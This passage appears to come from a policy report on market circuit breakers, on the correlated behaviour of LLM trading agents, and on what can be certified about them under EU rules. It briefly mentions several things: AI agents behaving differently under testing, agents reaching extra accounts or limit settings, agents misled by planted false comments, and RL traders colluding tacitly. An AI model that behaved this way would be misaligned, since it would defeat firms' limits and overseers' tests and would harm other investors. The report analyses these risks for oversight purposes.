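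The disturbance in this example is bounded, since it is always 1, but the system multiplies it by x². Kolathaya and Ames repair the controller by setting u to −x², which guarantees that x never exceeds 2.25. The repair works because the system also multiplies the control by x² and nothing limits the control's strength. At x = 2, the controller contributes −16 to x's rate of change, and the disturbance contributes 4.

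The same thing can happen to the distance x from a price limit. Suppose the disturbance is δ at the limit and grows by k for every unit that the price goes past it, because the breach forces some investors to sell. Beyond the limit, where x is negative,

dx/dt = −αx − δ + kx

If k is less than α, this settles at x = −δ/(α − k). Writing ρ for k/α, the breach is

(δ/α) / (1 − ρ)

which is the ordinary breach multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the breach is 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 or above, it grows without end.

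An engineer could respond by making α larger, but an exchange can't. Once x is negative, the term −αx represents buying that pushes the price back up. Exchanges don't buy shares, so the buying has to come from investors who find the lower price attractive, and the exchange can only give them time to act.

### A toy model of forced selling

The same multiplier appears if we follow a fall in price round by round. Suppose that whenever the price falls by 1 percent, some investors have to sell, and that their sales lower it by a further ρ percent. A shock of size s then causes a second fall of ρs, a third of ρ²s, and so on. If ρ is less than 1, the falls add up to

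s / (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to a shock of 2 percent. The last column gives the largest shock a market could absorb without falling more than 10 percent in total. All figures are percentages of the starting price, and the values of ρ are invented.

| ρ | Total fall after a 2 percent shock | Largest shock that keeps the fall within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
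| 0.9 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 1 or more | No limit | None |

At ρ = 1, each round of the cascade is as large as the one before, so no finite margin is enough, however small the shock. A real price cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so something outside the model must end the cascade, such as new buyers arriving or sellers running out.

The multiplier also makes the estimated total fall sensitive to errors in ρ, especially when ρ is near 1. Mistaking 0.5 for 0.55 changes the estimate from 4 percent to about 4.4 percent, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.95 changes it from 20 percent to 40 percent.

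The value of ρ depends on how much selling a fall causes and how far that selling moves the price. In the earlier example of leveraged funds, ρ was 0.2. If buyers withdrew and the same sales moved the price five times as far, ρ would be 1 without any change in the funds. The nearly empty E-mini order book of May 2010 suggests that a change on that scale is possible.

The model leaves out buyers who act because the price has fallen. They reduce ρ and can make it negative, in which case a fall partly reverses. Most market falls end without a cascade, so ρ is probably well below 1 most of the time, but a safety guarantee also has to cover the times when ρ is close to 1 or above it.

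### Estimates of feedback in real markets

Researchers have tried to measure a related quantity, the branching ratio, which is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains that if the ratio is below 1, chains of events die out and the ratio equals the share of events that come from inside the market rather than from outside news. At a ratio of 0.9, each outside event leads to an average of ten events, including itself.

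Filimonov and Sornette estimated the ratio for E-mini price changes from 1998 to 2010, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), they report that the ratio rose over those years and that growth in trading does not explain the rise. But according to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud used a method that assumes less about how events trigger each other, and found that the ratio had been close to 1 and stable for ten years.

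The branching ratio includes price changes in both directions, so a small fall followed by a small rise counts as two events even though the price ends where it started. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean the market was always on the verge of collapse, because a market can have such a ratio and hardly move. The toy model's ρ covers only falls that cause further falls, and it is harder to estimate because large falls are rare. If specialists can't agree on whether the simpler branching ratio was rising or stable, a regulator should not expect to know ρ to within 0.05.

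### Combining separate guarantees

In the flash crash, each trading program could have met its own specification while the market as a whole broke down. *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (2020) uses control theory to show when separate safety guarantees for two systems that disturb each other imply a joint guarantee. In the simplest case, a deviation of size r in the first system causes a deviation of at most a·r in the second, and a deviation of size r in the second causes one of at most b·r in the first. The combined system is safe if a·b is less than 1, which is the same condition as ρ < 1.

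For example, suppose a 1 percent fall in index futures lowers share prices by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent fall in shares lowers futures by 0.9 percent. The product of these two responses is 0.72, so a shock to the futures ends up about 3.6 times as large. If shares instead fall by 1.1 percent for each 1 percent fall in futures, the product is 0.99 and the shock ends up 100 times as large. Someone who studied only one of the two markets could not tell these cases apart.

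*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (2020) extends the approach to any number of parts, again under a condition on how strongly they affect one another. *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (2024) covers systems that can jump suddenly. Its condition for each part includes the barrier functions of all the parts connected to it, so engineers can't design the functions independently unless they accept a stricter condition. A trading firm that wants to certify its own system has no access to its competitors' systems, so it would need someone else, perhaps a regulator, to guarantee a limit on how strongly the firms affect one another.

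### Measurement errors, delays and price jumps

A measurement error leads to a wrong control action, so a margin can cover it in the same way as a disturbance. But Nanayakkara and colleagues found that a very large margin reduces the measurement error the system can tolerate, because the controller then reacts sharply to small changes in the measured state, and a small measurement error produces a large control error. Their guarantee also assumes that the measurement error is bounded.

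In a market, such a bound may have to be wide. On 24 August 2015, the official S&P 500 index understated the fall in share prices by 2.8 percentage points. With errors of that size, the exchanges would have to halt trading at a measured fall of 4.2 percent to be sure of acting before the true fall exceeded 7 percent. They would then halt trading on many days when the index was correct and nothing was wrong. Improving the measurement was less disruptive than widening the margin.

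*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* tests the effect of delay on a simulated car approaching a slower one from 105 metres behind. The car's commands take effect after 1.2 seconds. A safety filter that ignored this delay broke the limits on both distance and acceleration, while one that predicted the car's state 1.2 seconds ahead kept within them. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, it broke the distance limit again, but adding a margin for prediction errors prevented this. The proof assumes that these errors have only a limited effect on the control, and that the commands already on their way keep the car safe until the first new one takes effect.

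The car in front drives at a constant 14 metres per second whatever the car behind does, so its position is easy to predict. To predict a price over the same delay, an exchange would have to predict how traders will react to the fall. How much a late halt matters also depends on this reaction. At ρ = 0.5, a 2 percent shock grows to 3.5 percent after three rounds of the toy model and 3.9 percent after five, so halting two rounds late makes little difference. At ρ = 1.2, the same delay lets the fall grow from 7.3 percent to 14.9 percent.

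A controller has no chance to act during a price jump. Portfolio insurance, a strategy for protecting an investor's savings, illustrates this because it works much like a barrier condition. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) describes an investor who chooses a floor and holds risky assets in proportion to the distance between the portfolio's value and the floor. The closer the portfolio gets to the floor, the less it can lose. If prices moved smoothly and the investor could trade constantly, the portfolio would never reach the floor.

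Suppose a portfolio is worth $100, the floor is $80, and the investor holds four times the difference, or $80, in shares. If the shares drop by 30 percent before the investor can sell, the portfolio loses $24 and falls to $76, below the floor. With a multiplier of M in place of 4, the floor breaks when shares fall by more than 1/M between two adjustments. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) calculates how often this happens in a model with price jumps. The floor broke in 0.1 percent of cases with a multiplier of 2, in 5.7 percent with a multiplier of 4, and in 15.5 percent with a multiplier of 6. These rates depend on the assumed size and frequency of the jumps.

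If a jump can be any size, no margin can rule out a breach, so the guarantee can only be probabilistic. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) aims only for a lower bound on the probability that a system stays safe when its random disturbances have no maximum size. Calculating that bound requires knowing how likely disturbances of each size are.

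Portfolio insurance also adds to the feedback. If the shares in the example fall by 5 percent, the investor's holding drops to $76 and the portfolio to $96. The rule now permits only four times $16, or $64, in shares, so the investor must sell $12. The sale protects that one portfolio, but if enough investors follow the same rule, their sales deepen the fall that the rule was meant to guard against.

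### Worst-case bounds, learning and adversaries

One reply to these problems is to assume the worst. A regulator who is sure that ρ never exceeds 0.8 can promise that a 2 percent shock will not become a fall of more than 10 percent, without knowing anything else about how traders behave. But it is hard to choose a limit for ρ that is both safe and useful. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, points out that as the assumed uncertainty grows, fewer actions qualify as safe, and eventually none may qualify even though a safe one exists. A regulator who assumes that ρ might reach 1 can't promise any limit on falls while the market is open.

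Regulators can also try to lower ρ instead of estimating it. They set the rules on borrowing and on leveraged funds, which determine much of the forced selling. But the other part of ρ is how much that selling moves the price, and that depends on buyers whom no one can force to stay in the market.

Another option is to learn the unknown terms while the system runs. Kamaldar's controller estimates quantities such as air resistance or crosswind, and when the system is close to its limit, it prioritizes the estimates that matter for safety. He proves that the system stays in its safe set while it learns, and he simulates examples including a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind. The controller can be less conservative than one designed for the worst case, but the form of the equations must be known, and the unknown quantities must be constant and within a known range. Kamaldar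 defends the assumption of constancy for physical properties such as drag, which are unaffected by a controller's estimates, but traders' reactions may well change once they know how an exchange responds.

The method in *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown Systems* (Sangeerth, Sundarsingh and colleagues, 2025) needs less prior knowledge. It estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements, along with how wrong that estimate may be. The system then stays in a slightly enlarged set with at least a stated probability. The method assumes that the unknown function is not too irregular and that the effect of the control is known exactly. The paper suggests collecting data by running the system briefly from many different starting points with the control switched off, which is practical for a robot arm but not for a stock market, because nobody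 can start a market from a chosen state of near panic.

Learning also fails if the important reaction has not happened yet. The Korean investor in the earlier example faced a forced sale once the shares had fallen by more than 16 percent. Price records from smaller falls contain no such sales, so a program that learned from them would predict no feedback from these loans. Data on the loans would be more useful than any number of price records from calm days.

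The last reply is to treat other traders as adversaries. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a controller can stay safe whatever an opponent does within stated limits. Van Wijk and colleagues mention recent work that combines it with barrier functions. Treating traders as adversaries is attractive for markets because it requires no theory of what traders want and covers someone who deliberately tries to trigger a halt.

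A worst-case guarantee requires limits on what the opponent can do. Suppose an opponent can sell at most 2 trillion won of shares, and each 100 billion won lowers the price by 0.25 percent, so the opponent can cause a fall of 5 percent. If ρ is 0.5, meaning each fall triggers forced sales by other investors that cause a further fall half as large, the total fall is 10 percent. To cover those forced sales, the regulator has to count the other investors as opponents too. The worst case is then that everyone sells at once and nobody buys, so the regulator can guarantee only that the price will not fall below zero. This approach is also too pessimistic about investors who buy during a crash because shares are cheap.

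### Limits that hold whatever traders do

None of this affects a price band's guarantee about executed trades, because the exchange can always refuse to match an order, whether ρ is 0.2 or 2. A firm can likewise enforce a 10,000-share cap on a program's position by blocking orders, provided it counts outstanding orders toward the cap.

A cap on the number of shares a program can buy or sell short sometimes also limits how much it can lose, whatever other traders do. A program that has bought 10,000 shares at $50 without borrowing can lose at most $500,000, because a share price can't go below zero. A program that has sold 10,000 borrowed shares has no maximum loss, because the price of buying them back has no ceiling. The cap is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second it limits the loss only under assumptions about how other traders behave.

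To promise that the market will not fall by more than 10 percent, a regulator would have to state the largest outside shock and the strongest feedback (ρ) that the promise covers, such as 2 percent and 0.8, and then keep checking both assumptions. If the funds and borrowers behind the forced selling grew by a fifth and buyers did not, ρ would rise from 0.8 to 0.96, and the same 2 percent shock would end in a 50 percent fall.

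## How AI trading agents behave together

The strength of market feedback depends partly on how many traders sell at the same time when prices fall. If many traders use the same artificial intelligence (AI) model, or models that react alike, more of them could sell at once, even if no firm takes a larger position. This concern is mainly about agents built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. An LLM trading agent uses such a model to choose and carry out trades with little or no human approval.

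### What investors use AI for

Professional investors mostly use AI to support human decisions. When the consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026, 55 percent had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, but only 5 percent used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions about recommendations or trades (InvestmentNews, *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots*). Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected human traders to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

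AI use is further along in trade execution, where a survey of North American traders at investment firms found that 15 percent already used in-house AI when carrying out trades (InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* (2025)). That figure may include software that only helps a person choose among ordinary execution algorithms.

Small investors can already use LLM agents to trade. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, counted at least ten retail brokers and software vendors that connected AI agents to customers' live accounts between January and June 2026. Some kept a person in the loop. Nine of the ten named Claude, a model made by Anthropic. This count of products doesn't measure how much the agents trade.

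Banks are also testing agents that allocate money. Business Standard's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperform 60/40 portfolio in historical backtests* describes eight agents that moved money between stocks and bonds in tests on the past two decades of market data. The best one beat a fixed portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year. But a model's training text may include accounts of the 2008 crash, and the bank's strategists warned against accepting such models' answers uncritically. Recorded prices also do not respond to the agent's trades, the same weakness that made recorded data misleading for the 2010 sell program.

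### Instructions in words

The program that sold for Waddell & Reed in 2010 followed a formula, so an engineer could calculate its sales for any level of volume. An LLM agent gets its instructions in ordinary language. In the simulated market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), one agent's whole strategy is to be "a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies". The model uses prices, waiting orders and its own holdings to decide what counts as an inefficiency and how much to trade, so nobody can calculate its orders in advance from that instruction.

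*Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) warns that descriptions that differ by degree may not produce corresponding differences in behavior. An agent told to be very cautious might sometimes take more risk than one told to be fairly cautious.

An agent's behavior can also change when its provider updates the model, even if the trading firm keeps its instructions the same. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave the same trading task to two successive versions of Claude. The newer version nearly always bought on good news and sold on bad news, while the older one often traded on one kind of news and did nothing on the other. The newer version also ran in a mode that gave it more time to reason, so the update may not explain the whole difference.

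Finally, many firms may rent the same LLM and make the same mistakes with it, whereas they would probably make different mistakes if each wrote its own execution algorithm. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this concern in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported his worry about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported his warning that heavier use of AI models could lead to herd-like trading.

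### Why correlation matters

Suppose that each of N traders buys or sells a random amount every minute, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Let c be the correlation between any two traders, which is 0 if their trades are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of their combined trades is

σ√(N + N(N − 1)c)

| Number of traders | Unrelated trades | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.3 |
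|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10σ | 14σ | 55σ |
| 1,000 | 32σ | 105σ | 548σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 1,005σ | 5,478σ |

If the trades of 100 traders are unrelated, most of the buying and selling cancels out. Suppose each trader's net purchases per minute have a standard deviation of σ, and market makers can absorb a net imbalance of 20σ. If the combined trades follow a bell curve, the imbalance exceeds that limit in about 5 percent of minutes when trades are unrelated. It does so in about 72 percent of minutes when the correlation between each pair of traders is 0.3, even though each trader's own trades are no more variable.

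In a large market, even a correlation too small to notice between two traders can matter. If every pair among 10,000 traders has a correlation of 0.01, their combined swings are about ten times as large as they would be with no correlation.

A hundred traders with a correlation of 0.3 provide only as much diversity as 3.3 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.7 by the same formula.

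A high correlation is not always harmful. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a rush of buyers brings the price closer to $120. So it also matters whether AI traders tend to be right or wrong when they make the same trades.

### Bubbles and herds

In a classic laboratory experiment, people trade an asset whose value they can calculate, and they often push the price far above that value. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with six LLMs in *LLM Trading*. Each market had 20 copies of one model trading for 30 periods. Each period, the asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5 percent interest. At the end, each unit of the asset paid 14. Since 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, the asset was worth 14 throughout.

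For comparison, Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with human traders. The average human price was typically about 21 away from the true value. In the LLM markets, the typical error ranged from about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 5 for GPT-3.5. These figures are square roots of the reported mean squared errors. Grok-2 produced a much smaller bubble and crash than people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the true value.

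Mixing the models did not reliably prevent bubbles. In three further markets with four copies of each model, the price stayed near 14 in two and formed a bubble in the other. Three runs are too few to tell how often bubbles would form. The task also suits LLMs because the experiment is well known and the value follows from a textbook formula, which real shares don't have.

Lopez-Lira's market is more realistic in that it has an order book. Eight agents, all using GPT-4o, trade a share worth $28. When the price started at $14, it rose toward $28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Lopez-Lira suggests the agents correct low prices better than high ones.

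The experiment's design may have caused some of that difference. Two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, and none were told to be pessimistic. An ordinary agent began with $1 million, enough to buy about 35,700 shares at $28, but had only 10,000 shares to sell and could not sell borrowed ones. More generally, the agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. A human trader might abandon a losing strategy, but many agents with the same instruction might all persist with it.

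#### Copying other traders

Hansen and Lee studied herding, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four LLMs. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time.

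Across the versions of the experiment, the AI agents bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The agents ignored their signal in at most 9 percent of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20 percent. Hansen and Lee take this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

But copying is sometimes the most profitable choice. In one version, the market maker doubts that there is any news and raises the price only slowly. The price after two purchases is about 58 by the paper's formulas. A trader who then receives a bad signal knows that the two buyers probably had good ones. This trader should value the asset at about 69, and so should buy despite the bad signal.

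The AI agents tended to miss opportunities to profit from copying. They copied more when Hansen and Lee told them when it was profitable, but still not readily. Financial firms would probably tune their agents for profit, so agents in real markets may herd more than the untuned ones in the experiment.

The agents also responded to details that should not matter. They did well when green stood for a good signal and red for a bad one, but made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee swapped the colors. If a real data feed used an unexpected label, every agent built on the same model might misread it at the same time.

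Each trader in this experiment had a separate signal, so agents that relied on their own information made different trades. Agents that all read the same news can make the same trade without copying each other. The experiment therefore can't rule out the correlated trading that worries regulators.

### When better models act more alike

Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) tested that kind of correlation directly. They gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario and removed the part of each model's trades explainable by the gap between price and value. Then they measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

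The remainders matched more closely for pairs of models with higher average scores on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Together, these two factors accounted for 47 to 58 percent of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. If this holds more widely, firms can't get much diversity just by buying capable models from different companies.

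Ross and colleagues also estimated that the average of a very large group of models would have a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Measured by standard deviation, the group's average would still vary about 70 percent as much as one model.

The link with ability is uncertain. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their measured correlation even if they had the same underlying tendencies. On the other hand, averaging five answers removes some of the randomness that would make the agents' individual trades differ. Some of the remaining agreement may also be sensible, because two good analysts should often respond similarly to a trend or a change in volatility.

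#### Accurate and false information

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues put LLM agents in a simulated market with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The share's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the agents received an estimate of it. The price stayed closer to the value when the market had more LLM agents. In a market with only LLM agents, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value.

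Large orders are an advantage only while the market can absorb them. In this market, the price moves by δ dollars for each net share the average trader buys, so a large δ means a thin market. The table shows a simplified case with no noise traders. The value has just jumped from $100 to $120, and every agent trades 1.5 shares for each dollar of the gap between price and value, about the rate that Ross and colleagues measured for Gemini.

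| δ | Price after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $106.00 | $110.20 | $113.14 |
| 1 | $130.00 | $115.00 | $122.50 |
| 1.5 | $145.00 | $88.75 | $159.06 |

Every agent trades toward the correct value in every round. In a deep market the price approaches $120 smoothly, but in the thinnest market the agents overshoot it by more each round. The swings grow whenever δ times the trading rate exceeds 2, so the agents that correct prices best in a deep market are the first to destabilize a thin one. Real agents might place smaller orders once they detected such swings. Testing a single agent would not reveal the problem, because one agent's orders barely move the price.

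Ross and colleagues then had every agent read eight false comments in each round, all saying that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and that the agent should trade on a lower figure. If the share is worth $120, an agent that believes the comments values it at $92 to $96 and sells at $100 when it should buy. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Depending on the model, 42 to 68 percent of orders moved the price toward the share's value, compared with all orders when the comments were neutral.

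The test was severe because the comments were unanimous and gave direct instructions, and no trader had reason to doubt them. Ross and colleagues also didn't run it with people, who might have believed the comments too. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's accuracy under normal conditions is a poor guide to how it will act when its information is wrong, and that adding more agents with the same information doesn't help.

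Even with neutral comments, volatility rose with the proportion of LLM agents. Prices that follow news more closely can move more suddenly, so a market that prices stocks better might hit its price bands more often.

#### Evidence that models differ

Alpha Arena, a contest with real money run by the startup Nof1, gives a different impression. Eight leading AI systems each received $10,000 to trade American technology stocks in each of four two-week competitions. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported that the systems lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falls.

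These differences contradict Ross and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because two traders with very different habits can still both sell when the same bad news arrives. Testing for that would require comparing the systems' trades minute by minute, particularly during sudden falls. The contest also compared different models, so it can't show how alike a thousand copies of one model would be.

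### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also harm a market by learning not to compete. Economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most. According to Lopez-Lira's summary of their 2024 paper, the programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate.

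A small example shows what they can gain. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and for simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares each trader buys | Final price | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| They hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |

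Both traders earn more when both hold back, but each can earn even more by cheating. If one buys 2,500 shares, the other can buy 3,750 and earn about $14,060. One way to prevent this is a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back until the price moves far enough to suggest cheating, then trades aggressively for a while. Cheating then brings a brief gain followed by a period of lower profits.

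The programs can also reach a similar result through a mistake in learning, with no agreement or threat to detect. If a program loses money on a large order through bad luck, it may rarely try one again. If its rivals have similar experiences, they all end up placing small orders, and the high profits that result reinforce the habit.

Either way, other investors learn less from the price. In the example, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value, compared with two-thirds of the way under competition. A limit on each program's orders would not help, because the programs are already trading too little. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, included collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity among the risks of autonomous trading agents (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify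 market stress*).

These results may not apply to LLM agents. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared reinforcement-learning programs with LLM agents in a game where investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. The reinforcement-learning programs all withdrew even when the fund was sound, because after bad early results they had learned not to stay invested. The LLM agents never withdrew from a sound fund, but their decisions were hard to predict when its condition was middling. Knowing only that a trader uses AI is therefore not enough to predict whether it will join a run.

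### From simulations to real markets

Most of these experiments used models that were old by late 2026. Henning and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Hansen and Lee's newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but if Ross and colleagues are right about how ability affects mistakes, the ones that remain could be more alike.

Some simplifications probably exaggerate the danger. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market started with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, which made their trades more alike. Real funds differ in size, holdings and instructions. Real markets also have traders who would profit by betting against an obvious shared mistake, if they had enough money to wait for the price to recover.

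Other simplifications make the simulated market look safer than a real one. The market maker in the same simulation always quotes buying and selling prices 0.5 percent apart and never withdraws, as many firms did in May 2010. No agent has borrowed money, and no owner switches an agent off after a loss. Real owners probably would, and if they used similar loss limits, their agents would also stop buying at the same time.

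It is also unclear whether LLM agents would rush to trade before a halt, because none of the LLM market experiments described here included a circuit breaker. An LLM's training data may include descriptions of the magnet effect, so the LLM could anticipate a halt without ever having experienced one.

Researchers also can't fill the gap by using LLMs to simulate human traders. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran year-long simulations in which agents could change their trading style every ten trading days, and found that they only partly behaved as theories of human investors predict. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) concludes that there are no studies of how large numbers of such agents affect a market, and treats simulations as a source of hypotheses. That seems appropriate, because simulations show that ordinary models can produce correlated trading and that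 it can cause harm under some conditions, but they can't establish how strong the correlation or feedback would be in a real market, which a safety guarantee would require.

Central banks are starting their own simulations. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, will have LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS's *Project Logos*, 2026). According to a poster for the project, they will also look for the causes of correlated behavior, examine whether stress amplifies it, and test ways to change it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has linked this work to the question of whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models (The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering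 market meltdowns*).

BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results by December. The project studies how managers divide their portfolios, so it may reveal more about whether funds end up owning the same assets than about what their agents would do in the last seconds before a halt.

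## What can be certified about an AI agent that trades

A firm that wants to let an AI agent trade could seek a certificate for any of three claims: that the agent's orders will stay within fixed limits, that the agent behaves acceptably in a particular simulated market, or that the real market will stay orderly with the agent in it. Firms can already enforce order limits and test behavior in simulations. The claim about the whole market depends on other traders, and neither of the other two implies it.

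### What evidence each claim needs

A limit on orders is enforced by the software between the agent and the exchange. Engineers can check that this software rejects every order above the limit, that it counts orders still waiting in the market toward the limit, and that the agent has no other way to trade. They don't need to know how the agent makes decisions, so the same check works for a simple formula and for an LLM. But an LLM agent that can use other software might gain access to a second account or to the settings where the firm stores the limit, so engineers also have to check what the agent can access.

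Claims about an agent's simulated behavior are statistical and require many trial runs. If an agent gets through 1,000 independent simulated trading days without a failure, we can conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of such days. That could still mean a failure about every 16 months. The figure applies only to the tested version of the model, with the tested instructions, in that simulated market. Even then it may be too optimistic, because some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations, as Breeden (2026) pointed out in *Agents of change*.

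Showing that the whole market will stay orderly would require an upper bound on how much all traders might sell at once and a lower bound on how much buyers would absorb. It would also require a bound on how much further selling each fall in prices causes, since the cascade multiplier depends on it.

### A hundred agents in one market

Suppose 100 agents may each sell up to $5 million of the same stock per minute, and buyers can absorb $200 million a minute without a disorderly fall in price. No agent ever exceeds its limit. In a simulated market with the same capacity, one agent selling at its limit uses only 2.5 percent of that capacity and hardly moves the price. The claims about orders and simulated behavior are therefore both true. But if all 100 agents sell at their limits at once, they try to sell $500 million a minute, which is $300 million more than buyers can absorb.

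How often this happens depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose each agent sells at its limit in one minute out of five and does nothing otherwise. If the agents act independently, more than 40 of them sell at once in about one minute out of 800,000, or once in eight years of trading. If they all respond to the same trigger, they exceed the market's capacity in one minute out of five. Each agent's trading record would look the same in both cases.

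A guarantee that doesn't depend on how the agents behave requires either a limit of $2 million each or a limit that they share.

| Rule | Most that 100 agents can sell in a minute | Most that 10 agents can sell while the rest are idle |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million each | $500 million | $50 million |
| $2 million each | $200 million | $20 million |
| $5 million each and $200 million in total | $200 million | $50 million |

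The shared limit wastes less capacity but is harder to run. Each order must reserve part of the limit before it goes to the market. Otherwise, two agents could both find that $5 million is left and sell $5 million each. A single broker can manage these reservations for its own clients, but agents that trade through many brokers and venues would need a common system. A shared limit can also run out, which gives agents a reason to sell early, much as Subrahmanyam expected traders to do near a halt.

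Either rule guarantees a limit on how much the agents can sell, but not that the market can absorb it. If other traders are already selling $80 million a minute, only $120 million of capacity remains, or $1.2 million per agent. If buyers withdraw and total capacity falls to $50 million, even the $2 million limit allows the agents to sell four times what the market can absorb.

### What European rules require

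MiFID II, the main European Union law on financial trading, has two sets of technical standards for algorithmic trading. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to trading firms. The UK has kept its own version of it. RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), applies to exchanges and other trading venues.

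#### Testing

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, RTS 6 requires test methods that ensure the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary. The firm must test it separately from live trading, get authorization to use it from someone designated by senior management, and set limits in advance on its orders and positions and on how many instruments and venues it trades.

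No firm can fully ensure by testing that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading, because that depends partly on other firms' algorithms. In practice, the European Commission asks for something narrower, which the introduction to RTS 7 describes as testing how an algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market. Such tests provide evidence about behavior in a specified setting, but they would not reveal a feedback loop like the one in the 2010 flash crash.

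Venues must require their members to certify that they have done these tests and to explain how. Venues must also offer a place to test, either a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions or a set of practice securities. Members don't have to use it, and venues don't have to check the results of a member's tests or whether the tests were adequate. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the review behind it, as was the one that Knight's chief executive signed in 2012.

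RTS 6 also requires a yearly stress test. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This tests whether the firm's computers can keep up, but not what the extra orders would do to prices.

#### Monitoring and kill functions

The European Commission requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight's positions grew by about $12 million every five seconds on average, so an alert that quick could have prevented most of the damage if someone had acted on it. Citigroup's system did produce alerts within seconds, but the sales continued for several minutes.

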